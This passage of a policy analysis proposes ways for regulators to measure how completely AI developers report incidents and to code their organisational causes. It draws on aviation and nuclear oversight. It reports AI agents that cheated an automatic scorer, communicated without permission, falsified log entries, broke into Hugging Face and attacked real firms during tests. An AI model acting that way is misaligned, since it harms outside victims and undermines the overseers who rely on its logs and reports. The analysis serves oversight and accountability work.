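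| EU Regulation 376/2014 | employers may not penalise staff for what they report; states do not pursue inadvertent breaches known only from a report; names stay out of national databases | wilful misconduct, serious and manifest disregard of an obvious risk; national criminal law still applies |

These schemes mainly protect individuals, and none of them stops an injured passenger from suing the airline. The AI proposals mostly concern protection for companies, which is more contentious. Without settling that dispute, a law could adopt the protections for individuals by forbidding developers to punish an employee who reports an honest mistake.

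Excluding deliberate violations from protection, as ASRS does, would make normalisation of deviance harder to detect. An engineer who skips a check because everyone on the team skips it has broken the rule on purpose, so the ASRS conditions would not protect them. Yet analysts need reports of these routine shortcuts to detect slow decline. An AI scheme should therefore protect people who report shortcuts that have become customary, and exclude only concealment, recklessness and intent to harm.

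### The dispute over safe harbours

A candid incident report may set out which safeguards failed, when the company discovered the failure and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew would find these details as valuable as a safety engineer would. According to Lawfare, American courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that admits in a report to skipping a standard test therefore gives plaintiffs evidence that it was negligent.

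This is why GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposed protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. To support voluntary commitments, it suggested that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

LawAI, which published Arnold and Llerena's analysis, opposes protecting companies from liability in exchange for compliance. It considers such safe harbours risky because nobody yet knows how large the dangers of AI are or how well the precautions work. It also sees no need to remove ordinary negligence law, since companies that follow good practice can already cite this in their defence. A reader commenting on Accascina's article argues that, after a summer of escapes from test environments, lawmakers would find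 it hard to justify offering AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares liability and immunity with a no-fault scheme that compensates victims quickly without establishing who was to blame. Under such a scheme, developers would risk less by reporting candidly, since victims would not need the reports to prove fault. But if every company paid the same amount into the fund, careless developers would pay no more than careful ones.

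Much of this dispute comes from using "safe harbour" for different protections. It can mean waiving a regulator's penalties, keeping the report itself out of court, or cancelling the company's liability for the harm. LawAI's objection is strongest against cancelling liability, which the aviation schemes don't do for airlines. A narrower safe harbour could waive penalties and stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, while still letting them prove their case from logs and testimony. That seems reasonable to pilot, at first only for near misses and minor breaches. The protection should lapse if an audit shows that the company knew of an event and left it out, so that hiding an event is riskier than reporting it.

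A pilot also needs a measure of success. The regulator should estimate what share of incidents developers report, both before and after the change, using the methods described below. Counting reports is not enough, because an increase could come from more incidents.

A safe harbour only partly eases the tension between learning from incidents and holding developers accountable for them. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both goals, because they require opposite designs, and suggest a separate system for each. A regulator looking for slow decline needs candid reports and also has to act on them. It could use the reports to decide where to inspect, and base any penalty on what the inspectors find.

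### Confidentiality and whistleblowers in California

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors. The exemption does not make the reports privileged in court, so a plaintiff may still be able to obtain them from the developer. The state may also share them with the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government.

If nobody outside the government can see what a company reported, people who know about an unreported event can't point out that it is missing. Accascina suggests keeping reports confidential by default and publishing the lessons, with narrow and time-limited exceptions, and not letting the company involved be the sole judge of what is safe to publish. A regulator could also publish its estimate of how completely each developer reports, which would reveal nothing about any single event.

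Employees can also reveal incidents that a developer has not reported. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and pass the disclosures to their directors at least every quarter. The monthly updates are a sensible way to keep reports from going unanswered.

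However, these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor may not qualify, and neither may a product engineer who notices that monitoring has been off for a week. Bommasani and colleagues note that broader coverage would strengthen accountability but require developers to set up more reporting channels. They add that many whistleblower laws apply only to violations of law, while releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous but legal. SB 53 partly closes that gap by penalising large developers that do not follow their published safety frameworks. A small departure from an unpublished procedure would usually still not be covered.

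### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group with more than 120 member organisations, proposed a reporting system named the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, hosts the draft and collects comments on it. Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. SAFE was still a proposal in August, so it had no operator. The draft calls for independent governance in which no single company or part of the industry controls the findings.

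Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. A member reports when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Certain near misses count too.
2. The member warns affected organisations as soon as possible and sends SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
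3. It preserves the evidence, including the agent's instructions, actions and permissions.
4. Where appropriate, it publishes a preliminary account within 30 days, and it provides an update on repairs within 90 days.
5. SAFE looks for failures that recur across members and recommends shared controls.

Under the draft, whether an event is reportable does not depend on intent. A company that believed its agent was in a simulation would still have to report a real break-in. This rule is better than the state laws' clause on deception, which requires a judgement about what the model was doing.

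SAFE's weaknesses are in its incentives. It offers no safe harbour, and its backers hope that the habit of sharing cyber-threat information will be enough to get companies to report. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but supporting a draft is easier than filing an embarrassing report. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina objects that the plan has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the reports.

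SAFE would be useful for detecting decline at one company mainly as a second record. If a developer told SAFE about eight events in a quarter and listed five of them in its report to the regulator, someone should ask about the other three. But members might tell SAFE less if they knew the regulator would compare the two records. Checks that don't depend on willingness to report avoid this problem.

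### Logs as flight data

Airlines already have such a check. They routinely download their aircraft's flight data, and software compares each flight with set limits on measures such as approach speed and landing force. International standards require this of airlines that fly aircraft heavier than 27 tonnes. Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite explain that airlines also encourage pilots to file written reports, which describe the circumstances behind the recorded data. Pilots must report some events, such as an order from the collision-avoidance system to climb or descend. An airline can also require them to report every abandoned landing, or go-around.

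Go-arounds are easy to recognise in flight data, so an airline can check how many of them pilots reported. If the data show 40 go-arounds and pilots reported 30, the reports are 75 per cent complete for that kind of event. American airlines did this kind of combining on a larger scale. According to ISHN's *Better together*, they began pooling incident reports, without punishment for reporting, after the crashes of the mid-1990s and later added flight data.

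An AI agent runs inside software that passes on its instructions and carries out its actions, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that this software could serve as the agent's flight recorder. A developer could define what each event on the regulator's core list looks like in its logs, count the matches automatically and compare the totals with its periodic report. Monitoring outages and emergency stops would be the easiest to count. The volume of data is manageable. Uber has released parts of a system that reconstructs what agents did and why, and the Japanese technology site ITmedia reports in *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」* that the system handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

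Automatic counts miss types of events that nobody defined in advance. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that conventional monitoring may not capture unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also noted that an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Without a record made at the time, investigators may never find out what happened.

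Developers therefore have to keep their logs and not alter them. The federal guidance of October 2026 recommends tamper-resistant logs, but it is voluntary. One common way to make a log tamper-resistant is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If anyone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match. If developers sent the regulator their latest code every day, they could not recalculate the whole series undetected.

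This method proves that nobody has edited the log since, but not that the log was complete to begin with. When Anthropic gave contractors access to models without the usual safeguards, the setting it used also stopped flagged messages from being recorded. Developers should therefore have to report any gap in their logs, whatever the reason. The law should also set how long developers must keep the records. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a company that deleted its logs after 60 days might never have found it.

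### Auditing samples

An auditor can draw a sample of an agent's activity, read it and check whether the developer reported the incidents in it. A purely random sample rarely works because incidents are uncommon. Anthropic's first review found about one incident in 47,000 test runs, so an auditor who read 10,000 random runs would most likely find none.

Finding no incidents in a sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. An auditor who reads n random records and finds no incident can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Three thousand clean records are therefore compatible with a rate of one incident per thousand, which would mean 481,000 incidents across the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned.

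A better audit concentrates on activity where incidents are more likely, such as tests with internet access, long tasks and sessions that an automatic filter has flagged. It should add a smaller random sample of everything else, in case the filter misses a whole category. The auditor should choose both samples and not see the developer's incident list until the search is over.

Auditors can also plant simulated incidents in a test environment without telling the monitoring staff. If they plant 50 and the staff notice 35, the detection rate for incidents of that kind is about 70 per cent. The test doesn't show whether the company would have reported real incidents.

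### Reports from outside victims

Some incidents are known to people outside the company, as the breach of Hugging Face was. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents, so the office can compare their reports with the developers'. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users.

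Even a minor source of reports can help. According to Wei and Heim, employees of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7 per cent of all reports in the agency's wildlife data and added details to another 7 per cent that had already come from other sources.

But outsiders don't see failures that stay inside the company, and they may not recognise the ones that reach them. The operators of the Philadelphia website, for example, took the false tip for spam. A victim may also not know whose agent was responsible, which is why GovAI wants more reliable agent attribution.

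Public lists of incidents have similar gaps. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 incidents compiled by the security company Manifold. Only 12 per cent of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. Without those details, an analyst may be unable to tell whether a ledger entry and an entry in a developer's report refer to the same event.

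### Estimating how many events are missing

An audit finds only some unreported events. Auditors can estimate how many events both they and the developer missed by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included most of the fish.

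Suppose a developer reports 30 events for a year. Auditors search independently and find 20 events, of which 12 are also in the developer's report. The estimated total is

N = (developer's events × auditors' events) / events in both = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

The developer reported 12 of the 20 events that the auditors found, or 60 per cent. If it also reported 60 per cent of the events that the auditors missed, its 30 reports cover 60 per cent of all events, which puts the total at about 50. The two lists together contain 38 different events, so about 12 would be on neither list.

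The auditors can break down the 60 per cent further by looking for internal records of the eight events the developer left out. Suppose staff had recorded three of them and had not noticed the other five. In that case, staff noticed 15 of the 20 events (75 per cent) and reported 12 of those 15 (80 per cent). The developer needs better monitoring to catch events like the five that staff missed. The three that staff knew about but did not report are more worrying evidence about safety culture, although each may have an innocent explanation, such as an unclear definition.

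The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an event the developer reported is no more and no less likely to turn up in the audit than one it did not. This will rarely be quite true, and the direction of the error depends on why it fails:

- **Both find the same easy events.** A dramatic break-in is likely to appear on both lists, and a subtle failure on neither. The overlap is then too large, so the method underestimates the total and overestimates completeness. If another 30 events had left no trace that either side could find, the true total would be 80 and completeness under 38 per cent.
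- **The auditors rely on the developer.** If they search only the sessions that the company's own filter flagged, they inherit its blind spots, and the error has the same direction.
- **The auditors look where the developer did not.** If they concentrate on teams that seldom report, the overlap is too small. With 6 shared events instead of 12, the estimated total would be 100 and completeness 30 per cent, which may be much too pessimistic.

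The most common problem at AI developers is probably that events that are easy to detect appear on both lists, so a regulator should usually treat the estimated completeness as an upper limit. Estimating severe and minor events separately reduces the error. A third list, such as reports from outside victims, can help the regulator check whether two of the lists depend on each other.

Both lists must also cover the same period, use the same definition of a reportable event and count events in the same way. If the developer counted the visa applications as two incidents and the auditors counted 20, the comparison would be meaningless. If two entries describe the same event but are not matched, the overlap will appear too small and the developer will look worse than it is.

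A yearly estimate of completeness lets the regulator interpret a change in the number of reports. In the following invented example, the auditors find 20 events every year.

| Case | Developer's reports | In both lists | Completeness | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 12 | 60% | 50 |
| Second year, more candour | 40 | 16 | 80% | 50 |
| Second year, more silence | 24 | 8 | 40% | 60 |

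A regulator that looked only at the reports would have worried about the company whose reports rose by a third, although nothing there had become more dangerous, rather than the one whose reports fell by a fifth while the number of events grew.

However, twenty audited events are too few to support such conclusions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first year's completeness runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. Even if completeness had not changed, a difference at least as large as the one between 12 and 8 shared events would occur by chance about a third of the time. To reliably detect a fall in completeness from 60 to 40 per cent, auditors would need to find about 100 events in each year. Few developers have that many serious incidents, so the audit has to include minor breaches and near misses. Where even those are scarce, the regulator can combine several years or survey staff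 on whether they report what they see.

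## Attributing incidents to causes

Once a regulator knows which incidents happened, it needs to know why. A company whose incident rate has doubled may have deployed a riskier model, had trouble with one supplier, or stopped taking warnings seriously. Only the last is a decline in safety culture, and the regulator cannot detect it from the count alone.

People use "attribution" for two tasks. Agent attribution is working out whose system acted, and causal attribution is judging why an incident happened, including its organisational causes.

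### Identifying the system

In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in but that it did not know which model powered the system, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts. Hugging Face had plenty of evidence, since it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the two companies linked the break-in at Hugging Face to activity inside OpenAI by comparing their records. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. The next day, staff following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced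 two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

Agent attribution therefore depends on logs that a victim and a developer can compare. Each agent run needs its own identifier, and each action outside the company needs a timestamp. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared one login to an internal service, so the login didn't show which agent had used it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they had to estimate the times of individual actions because OpenAI's transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each agent. They also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications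 they saw were small, obvious tests, but they are a further reason to require tamper-resistant logs.

Causal attribution needs a different set of records, most of which only the developer holds.

| | Agent attribution | Causal attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which system acted, and whose was it? | Why was the incident possible? |
| Records | run identifiers, model versions, timed logs of outside actions, the victim's logs | earlier alerts and who read them, decisions to continue or stop, waivers, test plans, contracts, staff interviews |
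| Typical time needed | hours to days | weeks to months |
| Can records settle it? | often | rarely, because it requires a judgement |

### Why one incident reveals little about culture

Almost any single incident has a satisfactory technical explanation. For example, if a valve corrodes and the plant replaces it, the explanation may be correct and the repair sound, and the regulator can reasonably close the file.

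At Davis-Besse, an engineer would have filed the clogged filters, the coated air coolers and the acid on the reactor's lid under three different pieces of equipment. If someone had also recorded an organisational cause each time, they would have repeatedly recorded that staff treated the symptom without finding the source. That habit could explain all three problems, including what happened to the lid, which a faulty filter could not explain.

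Analysts can see safety culture in incident reports when incidents with different technical causes share an organisational cause. They can find such a match only if the causes are described in a fixed vocabulary. The EU Code of Practice calls for a root-cause analysis from developers but sets no list of causes, so two companies could describe the same failure in different terms, and analysts could not count the two cases together.

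### How nuclear inspectors code a finding

The NRC's vocabulary consists of *cross-cutting aspects*, its label for organisational causes that can show up in many unrelated inspection findings. Morrow and colleagues explain how inspectors use them:

1. An inspector writes up a finding, for example that a worker carried out maintenance without an approved work order.
2. The inspector judges what contributed most to the lapse. It may be an isolated slip, or it may reflect a wider problem with how the plant controls its work.
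3. If there seems to be a wider problem, the inspector chooses one of three areas: human performance, the plant's handling of problems it has identified, or whether staff feel free to raise concerns.
4. Within that area, the inspector narrows the choice to a component and then to a single aspect. The missing work order would fall under human performance, in the part that deals with work control.
5. At regular assessment meetings, NRC staff look for aspects that recur across the plant's recent findings.

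The rule of one aspect per finding makes counting simple. It also makes inspectors commit themselves, since they can't list every weakness they noticed.

However, inspectors can come to treat the label as a substitute for analysis. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) describes an NRC team's review of data from 2007 to 2021. The team concluded that coding had helped NRC staff identify plants with potential weaknesses. But procedures for investigating events also told inspectors to consider safety culture so that they would fully understand an event, and in practice inspectors only attached safety culture aspects to the deficiencies they had found. Their training on safety culture consisted of a self-study exercise, a computer-based course and some discussion within other courses.

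### How aviation codes several levels

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published in 2000, originated in American military aviation. It builds on the psychologist James Reason's idea that accidents result from mistakes by front-line staff combined with older weaknesses higher up in the organization. A coder starts with the act closest to the accident and works upwards through four levels, recording every category that the evidence supports.

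The right-hand column below illustrates the method on the decision to restart Davis-Besse in 2000 with acid still on the reactor's lid.

| Level | Categories | Possible coding of the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | errors of skill, decision or perception; routine or exceptional violations | violation: the plant's procedure required staff to remove the acid |
| Preconditions | surroundings, state of the staff, teamwork | poor access to the lid for inspection |
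| Unsafe supervision | inadequate supervision, badly planned work, known problems left uncorrected, violations by supervisors | known problem left uncorrected |
| Organisational influences | resources, climate, processes | modification postponed because of cost; cleaning time set by the restart schedule |

An NRC inspector would have had to choose one of these causes. HFACS records them all, along with the link between a worker's act and a budget decision made years earlier. It also separates exceptional violations from routine ones, which are habitual and tolerated by supervisors. A rising share of routine violations would be fairly direct evidence of normalisation of deviance.

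HFACS takes longer to apply, and the number of codes assigned depends on how thoroughly the investigators looked. A 200-page accident report will yield more organisational causes than a two-page one, even if the organisation in the shorter report has a worse safety culture.

### Whether coders agree

A trend in causes means little if two trained people would code the same incident differently. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

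κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most for rare codes. If two coders each apply a code to 10 per cent of incidents, they will agree by chance 82 per cent of the time, mostly because both leave it out. An observed agreement of 90 per cent then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

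Agreement between coders using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) varies widely across studies. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001) had coders classify the human causes of 119 American commercial aviation accidents and obtained a kappa of 0.71, which researchers usually call good. Li and Harris (2006) applied the system to 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force and found agreement of 72 to 96 per cent, depending on the category, with kappas from 0.44 to 0.83. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested an Australian military version on air traffic incidents and found low agreement, even when the same person coded the same reports again months later. A 2015 review of 14 papers judged most of the results acceptable and found better agreement where coders had more training, although two of its three authors had invented the system.

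Disagreement between coders can create a false trend. Suppose that missing monitoring contributes to 10 of a company's 40 incidents every year. A cautious coder records it as a cause in 6 of those 10 incidents and in none of the other 30. The coder's successor records it in 9 of the 10, but also wrongly in 3 of the other 30, which gives 12. The total has doubled although nothing at the company has changed. A regulator can catch this by having each new coder recode a sample of the previous year's files without seeing the old codes. A short list of causes with written definitions should also help.

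### Causes of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August 2026, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give three kinds of cause.

OpenAI blames the agents' behaviour first, identifying four patterns: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs for the main model.

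OpenAI also acknowledges that it had not applied its public products' protections to this test, and that its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning did not cover it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

The third cause is the company's handling of earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced an alert to agents in the same cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that an internal service had been fully compromised. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, but the leaders of the response did not grasp how significant the agents' communication was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging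 Face began four days later.

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the agents' conduct, agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks contributed. But they think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's summary calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have got a perfect score without attacking anyone.

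*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary on Redwood's site, presents the findings of METR and Redwood's joint report. There are therefore two accounts of the breach, the joint report and OpenAI's, and only OpenAI's covers the organisation.

That follows from the terms of the outside investigation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of which covered why staff had missed the warnings. The investigation also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and OpenAI's own response. The agreed period started on 26 June, a month after the first warning, and almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators said they had noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

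The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in late July METR set out what a full investigation would need. METR's investigators later got part of what it had listed.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had |
|---|---|
| the ability to run every model involved | no access to the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents |
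| complete transcripts | about 1,300, with a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board |
| interviews with staff | conversations with nine researchers |
| searches of the training data | out of scope |

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, and the investigators say they could not rule out that it had misled them.

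Even METR's full list would mostly help explain why a model misbehaved. A regulator studying safety culture would also want the alert queue, the messages between teams and the record of who approved the restart on 7 July. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the May observation was lost by accident or whether staff had become used to such reports. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

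### One cause or several

Outside readers of the same evidence emphasised different causes. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If the reporting rules allowed only one cause per incident, these readers might each have chosen a different but defensible code.

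Allowing only one code per incident can also hide a common contributor. If missing monitoring contributes to eight of ten incidents but is the main cause of only two, the regulator will count it only twice. With unlimited codes, longer investigations produce higher totals. A reasonable compromise is to record one main cause and up to two contributing causes per incident, with analysts counting main and contributing causes separately. The main causes would then be comparable between companies, and the contributing causes would preserve some of the detail that HFACS records.

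### Hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a series of events ended consider that ending more likely than people who don't know it. A coder who reads about the May observation already knows about the July break-in, so the observation looks like an obvious warning. The staff who saw it may have been dealing with dozens of other oddities that week.

OpenAI's own wording shows how unsettled this judgement is. Its technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary published the same day changes "could" to "should", and so describes a failure rather than a missed opportunity.

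Coders can reduce hindsight bias by reading the file in order and recording what staff knew at each decision before reading the outcome. They should also check what similar warnings turned out to be. If on-call staff closed 200 comparable alerts in June and 199 were harmless, closing the other one was probably a reasonable mistake. If most of the 200 revealed agents exceeding their limits, staff had stopped reacting to a real danger. Coders should treat near misses the same way as harmful incidents, or the codes will partly measure how bad the outcome was.

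Hindsight is not a complete excuse, however. A fully compromised internal service was a serious finding on 5 July, whatever happened afterwards.

### Evaluations that went wrong through "misconfiguration"

In the weeks after the breach, several developers disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests run by Irregular, an outside testing company. The developers gave similar explanations but assigned responsibility differently.

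- **Anthropic** attributed its three incidents to a misunderstanding between itself and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).
- **Meta** blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a spokesperson's statement quoted by Willison, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems.
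- **OpenAI** used much the same explanation for a separate case, as ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports. ComplexDiscovery dates OpenAI's disclosure to 4 August. The Hugging Face breach, by contrast, began in OpenAI's own test environment.
- **Google** appears on Irregular's website as a customer, according to ITPro, which attributes no incident to it. Sharing a supplier with the other three is not evidence of one.

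Irregular said that its case was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

"Misconfiguration" explains how a model could reach the internet, but not who was supposed to check the connection, whether anybody did, or why the mistake lasted. In Anthropic's case, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that neither company knew about the connection until additional monitoring revealed it. The firm also reports that the tests ran without the safeguards and monitoring Anthropic uses on its public models, which Anthropic says would have blocked the attacks, and that in one incident the exercise's invented target had the same name as a real website, so the model attacked the company behind it. A wrong network setting doesn't explain why the monitoring was missing or why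 that name was chosen.

The label then spreads to public records. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, gives "a misconfigured test environment" as the cause for all three companies. Anyone counting causes in that database would record a technical fault from this entry and no organisational one.

If a regulator coded poor supervision of a contractor at three developers in the same summer, it might conclude that standards were falling across the industry, when a single mistake by a contractor they shared could account for all three cases. The regulator should therefore record the name of any supplier involved alongside each code.

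### Who should assign the codes

Developers have the records and understand their own systems, but they have an obvious reason to record the cause as "misconfiguration by a supplier" rather than "we did not check". Even an honest developer can misattribute an incident this way, because staff who regard a shortcut as normal won't think of it as a cause. A regulator can apply one standard to every company, but it will know far less about each incident and may have hundreds of minor ones to classify.

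The developer could propose cause codes for each incident and cite the evidence for them. The regulator would assign the final codes for every severe incident and for a random sample of the rest, and keep both versions. A large gap between the versions would give inspectors a good reason to look at how the company investigates itself, for example if the developer blames outside causes for 70 per cent of the sampled incidents and the regulator agrees in only 30 per cent.

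### An illustrative list of codes

No AI regulator has published a list of organisational causes comparable to the NRC's. The five codes below are only an illustration. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the Hugging Face breach, based on OpenAI's own account.

| Code | Apply it when | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Known problem left unfixed | staff had identified the weakness and it was still open | uncertain: staff knew that agents had reached the internet, but the July break-in used a different weakness |
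| Safeguard waived for schedule | someone skipped a required safeguard to save time | no evidence: OpenAI switched safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities |
| Warning not passed on | someone noticed a danger, but the people able to act did not learn of it or its significance | yes |
| Monitoring absent | monitoring that the developer already had did not cover the activity | yes |
| Contractor not supervised | the developer did not check safety work that it had handed to another company | does not apply |

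"Warning not passed on" is probably the best code for the main cause, because acting on the May observation would have given OpenAI about six weeks, whereas monitoring would have given it little more than a day. Another coder could reasonably choose "monitoring absent", since an automatic alert doesn't depend on one team realising what another needs to know. If the system allows contributing causes, it would record both codes.

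Trying the list on a real case also shows that it needs a sixth code, for warnings that people receive but discount. On 27 June the warning did reach the on-call staff, but they decided that the test could continue, and none of the five codes fits this. Something similar happened with the O-rings before the loss of Challenger.

The codes also need clearer definitions. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team knew of the event for about four weeks before the company told the Australian agency. The code "warning not passed on" would apply only if it covers warnings to outsiders. If it does, OpenAI would have the same code for two incidents with different victims. That would be a reason to look for a third such incident, but not proof of a pattern, because the two happened within weeks of each other.

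### The objection that the model is the cause

Some researchers would say that organisational codes overlook the more important cause, which is the model itself. OpenAI's agents looked for a way around their operator's rules, which a reactor does not do. If a model has learned in training to cheat and to persist whatever the consequences, better escalation may delay the next incident without preventing it. On this view, a regulator that codes management failures would be studying the controls on models while the models became better able to get around them.

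The objection is right that behaviour needs its own record, and OpenAI's four patterns could serve as a first set of behaviour codes. But the organisation also affects how a model behaves. OpenAI chose the training that rewarded probing and ran a test with apparently impossible tasks. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. That figure needs independent confirmation because it comes from the company's own test after the incident.

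For each incident, a regulator can record both the model's behaviour and the company's management of it, as HFACS does with the pilot's act and the airline's decisions, and then compare incidents. If one model keeps cheating in settings that the company manages well, the remedy is probably to retrain or withdraw the model. If warnings fail to reach the right people in incidents that involve different models and different behaviour, retraining any one model would not fix the problem.

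## Deciding when a pattern of causes calls for action

Suppose five of a developer's incidents in one year carry the code "warning not passed on". The regulator has to decide whether five is enough to act on. An *action threshold* is the number or pattern of reports at which a regulator must respond. Inspectors waste time on clusters that arose by chance if the threshold is too low, and may learn of a decline only from an accident if it is too high.

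The NRC has used such thresholds since 2006 in its cross-cutting issues programme, which looks for organisational causes that recur across a plant's inspection findings. NRC staff have reviewed the programme several times and rewritten its rules twice, leaving a good record of how such thresholds can fail.

### The Action Matrix

The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to oversee each plant. Every inspection finding and performance indicator is colour-coded by safety significance: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. A plant's colours determine which of the table's five columns it falls in. *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the NRC manual in force since May 2026, sets out the response for each column.

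| Column | What puts a plant there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only green results, or white findings that the operator identified itself | routine inspections |
| 2 | other white results | an extra inspection; a middle manager from the NRC meets the operator |
| 3 | one yellow result | a broader inspection; the head of the NRC's regional office or a deputy meets senior management |
| 4 | several yellow results or one red | a still broader inspection that covers safety culture; the operator meets the NRC's commissioners; orders are possible |
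| 5 | the NRC lacks assurance that the operator will protect the public | a shutdown order |

About 99 per cent of the results entering the matrix are green, according to McKenna, and no number of green results moves a plant out of Column 1. Davis-Besse had only green ratings until workers found the hole in its reactor lid. The NRC then expanded the cross-cutting issues programme to get some warning from minor findings. A cross-cutting issue leads to letters, meetings and inspections, but it doesn't move a plant to another column.

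### Four findings in four quarters

From 2006 to 2015, the NRC declared a "substantive cross-cutting issue" at a plant when at least four findings in four quarters had the same cross-cutting aspect (the organisational cause that the inspector judged most important) and the NRC's regional office had concerns about the operator's ability to deal with it.

A 2014 review, which McKenna summarises, found no correlation between having such an issue and a plant's performance in the Action Matrix. Some plants had several issues open through several assessments and did not appear to take meaningful action. The reviewers also thought four findings was too low a threshold, because operators reached it before they had time to correct the problem.

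The correlation may be missing because the warnings were meaningless, or because they led the operators who received them to improve. The reviewers acknowledged that they could not tell how many operators had acted because of the threshold. A regulator could investigate this by comparing plants just above the threshold with plants just below it, which should otherwise be similar. If warnings help, plants with four findings should later do better than plants with three.

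### The stricter rule of 2015

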